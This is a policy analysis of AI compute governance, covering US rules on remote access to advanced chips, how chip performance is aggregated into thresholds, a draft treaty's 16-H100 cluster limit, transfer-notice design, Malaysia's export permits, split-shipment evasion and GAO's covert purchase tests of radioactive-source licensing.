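The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips to get around the ban on buying them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. In the rule's introduction, BIS argues that computing power at this scale can train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

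Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them abroad. Four countries in Southeast Asia became top-ten importers of AI chips in the years after the controls tightened, according to the National Law Review. Import figures do not show how many of these chips served Chinese customers, and some may have been smuggled onward.

One objection is that BIS may lack the legal power to regulate a service. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*,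 2026), but it has not become law.

BIS can reply that the licence applies to the hardware and that it has long controlled how buyers use exported goods. That argument is stronger for a new shipment than for chips a data centre bought years ago, where only computing time is being transferred.

Lawyers also object to BIS's reading of the 2023 control. BIS maintains that the control always covered data centres used mainly by restricted companies, and it advises companies in breach to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A company that relied on the published advice about cloud services would have had little reason to think it was breaking the rule.

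The 12 million threshold is low in practice for data centre operators, since a single customer with 95 eight-chip H100 servers crosses it. WilmerHale calls it notably low because the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence, but this comparison is somewhat unfair, since that allowance was never open to Chinese companies. Their alternative to renting is applying to buy the chips directly, and BIS presumes that it should refuse most such applications. WilmerHale also complains that the deadline for existing data centres depends on a "significant" amount of computing power, which the rule does not define, although BIS seems to mean the same 12 million.

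BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the amount and how it is added up to be main subjects. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Whether computing power adds up

All these totals assume that two chips do twice the work of one. This holds well for some kinds of work, such as running a small trained model for many users. Each chip can serve different users, so twice as many chips can answer twice as many questions.

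Training a large model is less simple, because the chips depend on each other's results. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model used 43% of the theoretical speed of 8,192 H100s and 41% of the speed of 16,384, so doubling the chips gave about 1.9 times as much useful computation. Adding up TPP is therefore a reasonable way to compare clusters of fast chips with good links.

Chips with poor links lose much more. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 42 of those. The two groups have a similar aggregate TPP, about 206,000 for the H100s and 223,000 for the gaming cards. But each H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, and each gaming card at only about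 64, so the gaming cards would spend much more of their time waiting for data.

Software can reduce the waiting. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained a language model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents and connected over the ordinary internet, and reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing. The model had 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the size of Meta's, so this doesn't prove that the method works for the largest models. It still supports BIS's decision to count data centres with only digital links between them, since distance alone doesn't stop chips from working together.

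A sum of TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models. A rule could set a separate threshold for total bandwidth and apply when either threshold is reached. The 758 H100s that cross the 12 million TPP threshold have a combined bandwidth of about 2.5 million gigabytes a second. It would take 635 H20s to match that bandwidth, but about 5,070 to reach the TPP threshold.

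BIS's totals count qualifying chips in full and leave out the rest. The Diffusion Rule's allowance counted only chips that met the main licence criteria, such as a TPP of 4,800 or more, and WilmerHale describes the total in the new rule as the sum of the "advanced" chips and listed equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H20s has about 23.7 million TPP but would apparently count as zero.

### Squaring the computing power

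The effective kilogram avoids that kind of jump because squaring the enrichment discounts uranium gradually. A drafter could weight chips similarly, by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's and squaring the result. The last two columns below show how many chips would equal the 758 H100s in the November threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Weight, linear | Weight, squared | Number needed, linear | Number needed, squared |
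|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 5,070 | 33,900 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 2,400 | 7,620 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 1 | 758 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 334 | 147 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 223 | 66 |

Squaring each chip's total processing performance (TPP) before adding up the total would concentrate the controls on the newest chips. A customer would cross the threshold with a single rack of 72 B300s, but could rent 33,000 H20s, which together have the TPP of about 4,900 H100s, without reaching it.

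Whether that is sensible depends on how much speed is lost when many slow chips do the work of a few fast ones. Let the weight of a chip be its relative speed raised to a power *a*, where *a* = 1 gives a plain sum and *a* = 2 gives squaring. Ten chips, each a tenth as fast as an H100, then count as

10 × (1/10)^*a* = 10^(1 − *a*)

If a chip counts as its speed relative to an H100, raised to the power *a*, then ten chips with a tenth of an H100's speed count as 0.1 H100s when *a* = 2. Squaring is therefore right only if the ten chips lose 90% of their combined speed. If they lose 30%, the correct power is about 1.15. Meta's figures imply a loss of about 5% when the number of chips doubles, or a power of about 1.07. Slower chips often have slower links too, so their power is probably higher, but nothing in this evidence comes close to 2.

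Squaring would also bring back the problem of what counts as one unit. If a B300 counts as one chip, its squared weight is 11.6. If its two dies count separately, each has half the TPP and a quarter of the weight, so together they weigh 5.8. The maker could halve the total by changing what it calls a chip, which would have no effect on a plain sum.

Uranium does not have this difficulty, because cutting a piece in half does not change its enrichment, whereas dividing a two-die package into its dies halves the TPP. Performance density, which BIS already uses, is more like enrichment, since two identical dies have the same density apart as together. Multiplying TPP by density would discount old and weakened chips without depending on the definition of a unit. It would still count an H20 as about a forty-fifth of an H100, because the two chips have the same area of silicon, even though the H20's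 faster memory may let it run some models just as quickly.

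## How small an amount of computing power matters, and the case for notice of every chip

The IAEA could choose a threshold amount for plutonium by working backwards from the harm it feared, because weapon designers know roughly how much a bomb needs. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is the number that could train a dangerous AI model in a realistic time.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed such a number in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it, much as the OPCW runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher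 and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

### From a feared model to 16 chips

The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A run above 10^22 needs a report to the Technical Body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before it starts. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23 operations.

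The draft also limits hardware. A cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents may operate only in a facility that the government has declared, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Smaller clusters may stay where they are, without monitoring. The draft converts chips by TPP, and 16 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 253,184, about 2% of the 12 million in the American rule of November 2026.

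The hardware limit follows from the training limits, because the speed of a cluster determines how long a run takes:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The table gives the other results.

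| Operations | What the draft does above this amount | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Requires a report and approval | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 | Bans further training of existing models | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 | Bans training | 2 years | 4 years |

Half speed is the more realistic assumption for 16-bit arithmetic, since Meta achieved 41–43% of the theoretical speed with Llama 3. Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days and two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed. That gives the same rate as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second.

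Somebody with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore pass the reporting limit within a week or two. The authors accept this because models trained with 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless. Reaching the banned amount would take years, which they call "somewhat impractical". The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 16 H100s would need at least 200 years to complete one.

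The same formula gives a different limit if the drafter chooses a different time. To keep a run of 10^24 operations from finishing within 90 days, the limit could be about 130 H100s running at full speed. Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for choosing 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expected clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and enforcing a limit below 16 looked increasingly infeasible to them.

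The link between 10^24 operations and the harm is much weaker than the arithmetic. According to the paper, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. The paper sets the limit at 10^24 because that is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025. The limit is therefore based on what existing models have not done, plus a margin for better algorithms.

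Other proposals for international agreements set much higher limits, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists several. Two of them, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the amount in the draft treaty, and require a licence for training above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would also license clusters that perform more than 10^17 operations a second, about 100 H100s, while Aguirre would start at 10^18, about 1,000. A cluster just below the limit, running at full speed, would need 3.2 years to reach 10^25 operations under the first proposal and 116 days under the second.

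### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If 10^24 operations are just enough for a dangerous model today, a smaller number will be enough next year, and 16 H100s will complete them sooner. To keep the two-year margin, the Technical Body would have to lower the hardware limit as fast as the required number of operations falls.

Estimates of that rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six, from a 2024 study, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found models that matched earlier ones' capabilities with less training. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about ten, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because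 there were so few examples.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Estimate from | Limit after one year (H100s) | Limit after two years | Time until the limit is one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8 | 4 | 4 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 years |
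| 10 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| 60 times | Barnett, high end | 0.3 | 0.004 | 8 months |

Even at the slower rates, a limit on clusters becomes a limit on single chips within a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would reduce the two years to about 100 days, possibly without much warning.

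There is some evidence that small clusters would benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the measured gains may come more from larger training runs than from a stream of new inventions. If the gains depend on scale, someone limited to 16 chips would miss some of them. A treaty that banned large runs might slow progress for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

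The draft responds by restricting research that would make AI models more capable in general, and by letting the head of the Technical Body change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves it.

Faster chips create pressure to raise a fixed TPP limit. But as algorithms improve, a smaller order of chips is enough to train the same model, so a government worried about the models would want to lower the limit.

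### Training spread over many sites

A limit on each cluster assumes that a developer needs its chips in one place, but Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among several cloud companies, so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, to the way money launderers split bank deposits.

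Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across many linked sites, each within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and concluded that developers could exceed 10^24 operations this way, though less efficiently than in one data centre. The simulation was partly extrapolated from smaller experiments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs, and described work on detecting training runs split across sites as preliminary.

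Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's total accelerator memory as well as its speed, because memory restricts the size of the model that each site can work on. The draft treaty's definition of a cluster includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. This limit covers older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed, which a threshold in TPP alone would undercount. Barnett adds that governments could lower the limit for unmonitored clusters, though this would require more intrusive tracking, or ask internet providers to watch for the traffic that divided training produces.

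The draft defines a cluster by where the chips are and how they are connected, not by who owns them. A company with 15 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings therefore has nothing to declare. Together the 150 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 78 days at full speed, if the company found a way to combine them without much loss. Transfer notices could fill this gap if the authority added up the reported chips by owner, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with its allowance for each buyer.

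### Which enforcement task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how enforcement would change as smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous. They divide enforcement into keeping declared sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching undeclared sites, and finding undeclared sites that already exist. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, because the other two tasks deal with chips the authorities already know about.

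Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

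Electricity records help little at that scale, because a hundred H100-equivalents use about 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much. The paper cites an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts.

At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take 28 hours to perform the 10^24 operations that the draft treaty bans. A thousand would take 12 days, and a hundred would take 117 days. Satellites can reliably detect sites with 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the draft's limit of 16. Every site between those two sizes would have to be found some other way, through sales records, informants or inspections.

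Sales records already cover most chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that 20.2 million advanced AI chips existed and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres had located only 15% of the chips.

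The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, as the paper acknowledges. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, the paper cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The paper does not consider legal or commercial obstacles.

They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, whatever the threshold. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An authority could follow chips from these few factories to their first owners. If that worked, the authority would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chips already sold would remain hard to trace, and each year of sales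 without records adds to their number.

### The draft treaty's notice of transfers

Article V of the draft treaty requires states to notify the Technical Body of "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international", and sets no minimum quantity. States must give notice at least 14 days ahead, or as soon as practicable in an emergency. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chips are moving between countries, both governments must agree on the route and the handover with the Technical Body.

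The Technical Body must also approve each transfer before it proceeds, so the clause in effect requires a licence as well as a notice. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for sales between or within member states. Sales to states outside the treaty have a presumption of denial.

The notices for Schedule 1 chemicals and nuclear exports apply only when the item crosses a border. The draft also covers domestic transfers, which makes sense for chips because a company can build a dangerous cluster within one country. It treats broken chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so that nobody can report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

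Article V also allows stocks below the 16-chip limit to stay outside declared facilities, but their owners may not combine or network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to evade monitoring, or use them for banned training. States must not break up larger clusters to get below the limit, and must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of chips.

This fits badly with a literal reading of the rule requiring notice of any transfer. If a small company sells its two H100s to a firm in the next town, the state owes the Technical Body 14 days' notice. But the draft does not require the seller to tell the state, so the state could break the rule without knowing about the sale. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that governments should try to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. They considered a register of all such chips and sales but left it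 out, because they expected few of these chips to be unaccounted for once states had listed their clusters, and thought that whistleblowers would help to expose new ones.

The ban on moving small stocks around has the same weakness. An inspector who finds 12 H100s in a warehouse cannot tell whether they were somewhere else last month unless somebody recorded their location.

The draft's definition of AI chips makes the problem worse because it may include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be adapted to it. An annex that has not yet been written will set the precise wording. On the broadest reading, a student would need approval from an international body to sell a used gaming card.

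Article VI resolves part of the conflict. It requires states to track every new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Small unmonitored stocks would then contain only chips sold before the treaty, and would shrink as those wore out. Factories, shipping companies and declared sites would each have somebody responsible for reporting every move. A hidden stock would be most likely to grow through sales from declared sites to small owners, and those sales would need notice and approval. The notice requirement would be unenforceable mainly for resales among small owners.

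The drafters could remove most of the conflict by requiring factories and declared sites to give notice of transfers of any quantity, and other sellers to give notice only of transfers above a stated amount. INFCIRC/153 makes a similar division, since its transfer notices do not apply to small holdings that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards.

### Malaysia's permits and 30 days' notice

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that every export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The announcement came amid suspicions that smugglers were sending American chips through the country to China.

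The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower. It requires 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will use the chips in connection with weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or in dealings with people who work on them. The authority then decides whether the transfer may go ahead. After that, the exporter applies for the permit, attaching a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

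The directive does not mention American origin. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out both differences from the ministry's statement. It concludes that it is not yet clear how closely the ministry will examine exports for other purposes, such as a Chinese technology company's AI services. The paragraph on permits is loosely worded and could support the broader reading. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported in November 2026, without mentioning weapons, that American AI chips had needed permits to leave Malaysia since July 2025.

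Malaysia copied the American limits on chips' TPP and performance density, including the lower bands for which the United States accepts notice instead of a licence. There is no minimum number of chips, so the rules cover even a single H100. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside both the Malaysian and American lists.

A rule that requires notice only when the exporter suspects weapons use is unlikely to tell the government much. Most exporters have no such suspicion, and one who knows the customer is a weapons programme will not report it. The rule is more useful as a ground for prosecution afterwards.

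The directive also leaves out imports, and Malaysia requires no licence for them. In December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without knowing how many chips came in, a government cannot use its export permits to work out how many should still be there. For Schedule 1 chemicals and nuclear material, both the sending and the receiving state must give notice, so each has a record of what arrived.

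Malaysia now plans to require data centres to tell the government how many graphics chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that this will apply only to chips under American export controls. The government's 2025 directive did not ask exporters or importers for arrival figures.

### Whether every chip should need notice

Requiring notice for any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical makes sense if small amounts can do harm, lawful transfers are few, the item is easy to identify and one more notice adds little burden. AI chips meet these conditions only in part.

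A single chip is too slow to train a dangerous model. One H100 at full speed would need 117 days to perform 10^22 operations and 32 years to perform 10^24. But Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If a developer trained a dangerous model and its files leaked, a handful of chips would be enough to use it. The files for the largest openly available models are only about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily.

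In that case, notice of new transfers would come too late, because millions of suitable chips are already in use. Barnett argues that containing such a model could be prohibitively difficult, and that governments should prevent its training instead. For now, a single chip matters mainly because it adds to someone's total computing power. That is a weaker reason to require notice than the danger of a vial of sarin, though better algorithms would strengthen it.

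There are many lawful transfers. Each notice covers a consignment, which may contain thousands of chips. But even if the average consignment held 100, the existing stock of about 20 million chips would have produced about 200,000 notices over several years, or about 400,000 if both governments reported each transfer. Resales would add more.

An official can read every chemical notice, but there would be hundreds of thousands of chip notices, so software would have to add them up by owner and flag totals above a threshold. Each notice would matter less as a warning than as an entry in a register. To add the notices up correctly, the authority would need every exporter to use the same format and the same name for each company.

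Chips are easier to identify than chemicals in one respect. Each chip is a discrete object with a model name and usually a serial number, so there is no equivalent of shellfish that happen to contain saxitoxin. Scher and colleagues say that today's AI chips are distinguished by large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic circuits, but they concede that no clear line separates them from other chips. A rule requiring notice of any quantity therefore still needs a performance threshold for each chip. Using the American licence limit would require notices for some hobbyists' gaming cards but not for a warehouse full of H20s. A limit written for notices could exclude chips sold for gaming and include weaker data-centre chips, but like the NAC exception it would then depend on how the maker describes its product.

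A short form adds almost nothing to the price of an expensive chip such as the H100, which cost about $31,000 in 2025. The wait is a larger burden. Data centres regularly replace failed chips, and under the draft treaty's literal wording each replacement would need 14 days' notice and an approval.

The saxitoxin exception, which removes the waiting period but still requires notice, would also suit chips. An exporter could report a few replacement modules on the day they ship, and give two weeks' notice of a shipment large enough that an inspector would want to see it.

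The best argument for requiring notice of every data-centre chip rests more on the chance that the threshold will have to fall later than on the harm one chip can do today. Suppose that in 2026 an authority requires notice only of transfers of more than 16 H100s, and that by 2028 researchers can train a dangerous model on two. The authority can lower the threshold for new sales, but it has no record of the thousands of small consignments that buyers received in the meantime, and satellites will not find them. If it had required notice of every consignment from the start, it could add up the old notices and apply the new threshold.

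An any-quantity rule would not cover smuggled chips or the millions sold before it took effect, and a buyer who planned to hide a cluster would try to acquire it outside the system. The rule would still give the authority a good account of lawful sales, leaving fewer unexplained chips to look for.

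## Split shipments and the clauses against them

A buyer can try to avoid notice under any threshold above zero by ordering in smaller lots. A split shipment is one intended transfer that the parties divide so that each part stays below the threshold. Suppose a treaty required notice of transfers above 1,000 chips, and a company that had decided to buy 5,000 took them in six deliveries of about 830. No delivery would need notice unless the treaty required the deliveries to be counted together.

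A split order can look the same on paper as an ordinary series of small orders. Suppose one company divides an order for 5,000 chips into six shipments over a year to avoid giving notice. A cloud company that buys 830 chips every two months because its business is growing will have nearly the same shipping records, which do not show intent. An aggregation rule adds up deliveries whatever the reason for them, so both companies would have to give notice. A ban on splitting applies only to the company that divided its order to avoid giving notice, but an investigator has to prove that intent.

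Splitting a shipment differs from making a false declaration, because every document in a split shipment can be true. Adding up the declared amounts doesn't help if an exporter labels accelerators as ordinary computer parts or names a customer who will never receive them. Splitting also differs from designing a product to fall under a limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. Nvidia could then sell any number of the redesigned chips, so adding up the shipments would have made no difference.

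A scheme can combine order splitting with lies about who will use the chips. For example, ten front companies might each order 500 chips for one hidden buyer.

### Time, sender, recipient, route and parts

The three-month clause in INFCIRC/153 covers deliveries spread over time. A longer period would catch slower series, but exporters would have to give notice of more routine trade. Under a twelve-month rule, a fuel plant that sent a customer 0.9 effective kilograms in January would have to give notice of a routine shipment of 0.2 effective kilograms in November. The plant would also have to keep a running total for each destination and forecast its orders, because notice is due before the shipment that crosses the limit.

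A buyer can also order from several sellers. The rule can address this by adding up everything the buyer receives, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but no seller can see what the others have sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chip market with a few major distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, and concludes that tracking every chip through all of them would not be feasible.

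The authority therefore has to add up the sales, which it can do only if sellers report small ones too. In practice, a rule based on the total across senders requires a report of every sale, even if advance notice is due only above the threshold.

The parties can split an order among several recipients, such as subsidiaries of one group. Clauses against this usually count all companies with the same ultimate parent as one recipient. BIS added the ownership checks in its November 2026 rule to stop companies from avoiding this treatment through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review (2026).

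Ownership rules require honest exporters to trace the owners of every foreign customer, sometimes through several countries. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by half or more. It then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). INFCIRC/153 removes the need to trace owners by adding up transfers to each receiving state, so an exporter can't avoid notification by dividing an order among buyers in one country. This produces few notices because few companies in any country import nuclear material. With chips, ordinary trade would exceed a country-wide limit of 1,700 within a few days in many places.

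Shipments can also reach the same buyer through several freight companies or dealers. BIS covers this in License Exception LVS, which lets exporters send low-value goods to most countries without a licence. Each type of goods has a value limit per order, and the total value sent to one consignee in a calendar year may not exceed 12 times that limit, even if the goods pass through more than one intermediary.

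The same cap applies to an intermediary that receives goods for other people, which can hurt an honest distributor. Tucker Arensberg's *The LVS License Exception*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of computer equipment with a limit of $5,000 per order and a yearly cap of $60,000. If a distributor in Hamburg supplies 20 small firms with $4,000 of this equipment each in a year, it receives $80,000 worth and exceeds the cap, although each firm placed only one small order.

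Finally, the parties can divide the goods into parts or mix types that the rule counts separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export and Import of Radioactive Materials* (2005) prevents evasion by mixing with a method called the sum of fractions. The exporter divides the amount of each radioactive material by that material's threshold and adds the results. The threshold is 0.6 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) for americium-241 and 1 for caesium-137. A shipment with 0.3 of the first and 0.6 of the second comes to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is over the limit of 1, although neither material reaches its own threshold.

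Exception LVS counts goods under different control entries separately, so one order can contain $5,000 worth of each of two types of goods. But an exporter may not reduce the value of a machine by subtracting components that would need no licence if shipped alone. For AI chips, adding up total processing performance already prevents exporters from evading the threshold by mixing models. A die and its memory shipped separately would escape the count unless the rule also covered unassembled parts, which would mean several notices for the same chip.

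### How much can pass below a limit

The most that can move without notice is

*M* = *L* × *N* × *k*

where *L* is the limit, *N* is the number of sender and recipient pairs that the rule does not add together, and *k* is the number of counting periods. Five sellers and four buyers make 20 pairs, so under a rule that adds up neither side, 20 times the limit can move in each period. If the rule adds up all sellers to one buyer, *N* falls to 4. If one parent owns the four buyers and the rule counts them together, *N* falls to 1.

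One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. Under the three-month clause, one state can send another up to 1 kilogram in any three months without advance notice. The importer's notice requirement does not combine shipments from different suppliers either, so each additional supplier state can send another kilogram without advance notice.

| Supplier states | Most that can move in three months | Shortest time to move 8 kg |
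|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg | 21 months |
| 4 | 4 kg | 3 months |
| 8 | 8 kg | 1 day |

With one supplier, the first kilogram ships immediately and the other seven follow at three-month intervals. If importing states had to add up what they received from all suppliers, as the Additional Protocol requires for uranium in non-nuclear uses, shipping all eight kilograms would take 21 months with any number of suppliers.

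This gap is less serious than it looks. Very few states have separated plutonium to export, so it is very unlikely that four of them would each send a kilogram to the same customer by chance. Even if they did, the material would still be under safeguards at both ends.

Chips have many more possible buyers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 1,700 H100s a year for each ultimate consignee, someone who wanted 100,000 in a year would have needed 59 consignees with no common parent (100,000 ÷ 1,700 = 58.8). Using more sellers would not have reduced that number, because the rule added together each consignee's shipments from all sellers. If it had counted each seller's shipments separately, ten consignees buying from six sellers each would have been enough, since they would have made 60 pairs.

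When a limit applies per consignee, lowering it means that a split order needs more front companies, but each one is easier to set up. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 1,700 H100s cost around $53 million, so each of the 59 consignees in the calculation has to look like a company that could spend that much on hardware. If the limit were 170 chips, the order would need 589 consignees, but each would only have to look able to spend $5 million.

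### Calendar and rolling periods

The Diffusion Rule counted chips by calendar year, so a consignee could have received 1,700 H100s on 31 December and another 1,700 on 1 January. It would then have had to wait a year for more, which would have kept the long-run average at 1,700 a year. But a buyer who wants to build a cluster quickly cares about getting 3,400 chips in two days. Around New Year, 30 consignees could have received the 100,000 chips instead of 59.

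Any fixed period, whatever its length, allows twice the limit to be shipped within a short time around its boundary. A rolling period prevents this. On the day of each shipment, the exporter adds up shipments to the consignee over the previous 12 months, so a consignee that received its full limit of 1,700 chips on 31 December could take no more until the end of the following December.

The phrase "within a period of three months" in INFCIRC/153 doesn't mention calendar quarters, so it most naturally means a rolling period. With calendar quarters, four states could each send a kilogram of plutonium on 31 March and another on 1 April without notifying either shipment, and the 8 kilograms would arrive in two days instead of three months.

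Rolling periods take more work to track than calendar years. Under a calendar-year rule, an exporter keeps one total for each customer and resets it in January. A rolling total changes whenever an old shipment drops out of the period, so the exporter has to record the date of each shipment, and a buyer's statement of how much it has received is accurate only on the day the buyer signs it. Software handles this easily for one seller, but when a buyer has several sellers, each needs the dates of the others' shipments.

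Shorter calendar periods would be a compromise. A limit of 425 chips a quarter adds up to the same 1,700 a year but allows only 850 around the boundary between two quarters. However, a university that buys 1,000 chips once every five years would have to give notice under the quarterly limit but not under the yearly one. This would matter little if the duty were to send a short message, but much more if it were to apply for a licence.

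### The GAO's covert purchases

Regulators seldom find out whether a buyer could split an order in practice, because someone has to try it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tried it with radioactive material and reported its tests in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. For americium-241, Category 3 starts at 0.06 terabecquerels and Category 2 at 0.6. The NRC's 2005 rule required a specific licence, and advance notice of each shipment, for exports and imports in Categories 1 and 2. Several private individuals had asked the NRC to require advance notice for Category 3 exports too. It refused because no international guidance covered them, and because it thought the extra controls would delay the rule and harm trade. GAO's tests found a similar weakness below Category 2 in purchases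 inside the United States.

In 2007 GAO investigators applied for a licence in the name of a company that existed only on paper. The NRC issued it within 28 days without visiting. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers then agreed to sell them 45 gauges of the kind builders use to measure soil moisture. Such a gauge typically contains about 0.0015 terabecquerels of americium, so 45 hold about 0.07, just enough for Category 3. The investigators stopped before delivery. They had also applied in Maryland, which does its own licensing, but withdrew when officials said they would visit the site.

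The NRC briefly suspended licensing and then required a visit or a meeting for applicants it didn't know. When GAO tried again for its 2016 report, it set up three sham companies. Regulators turned down two, but the third got a licence after a site visit. With that licence, GAO got one seller to agree to supply a Category 3 source. It then altered the licence and got a second seller to agree to supply another. Together the two sources would have been a Category 2 quantity.

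For the 2022 report, GAO investigators forged licences and bought Category 3 amounts from two sellers. Both sellers shipped the material, which GAO refused on delivery and sent back. GAO concluded that it could have reached Category 2 by repeating the purchase.

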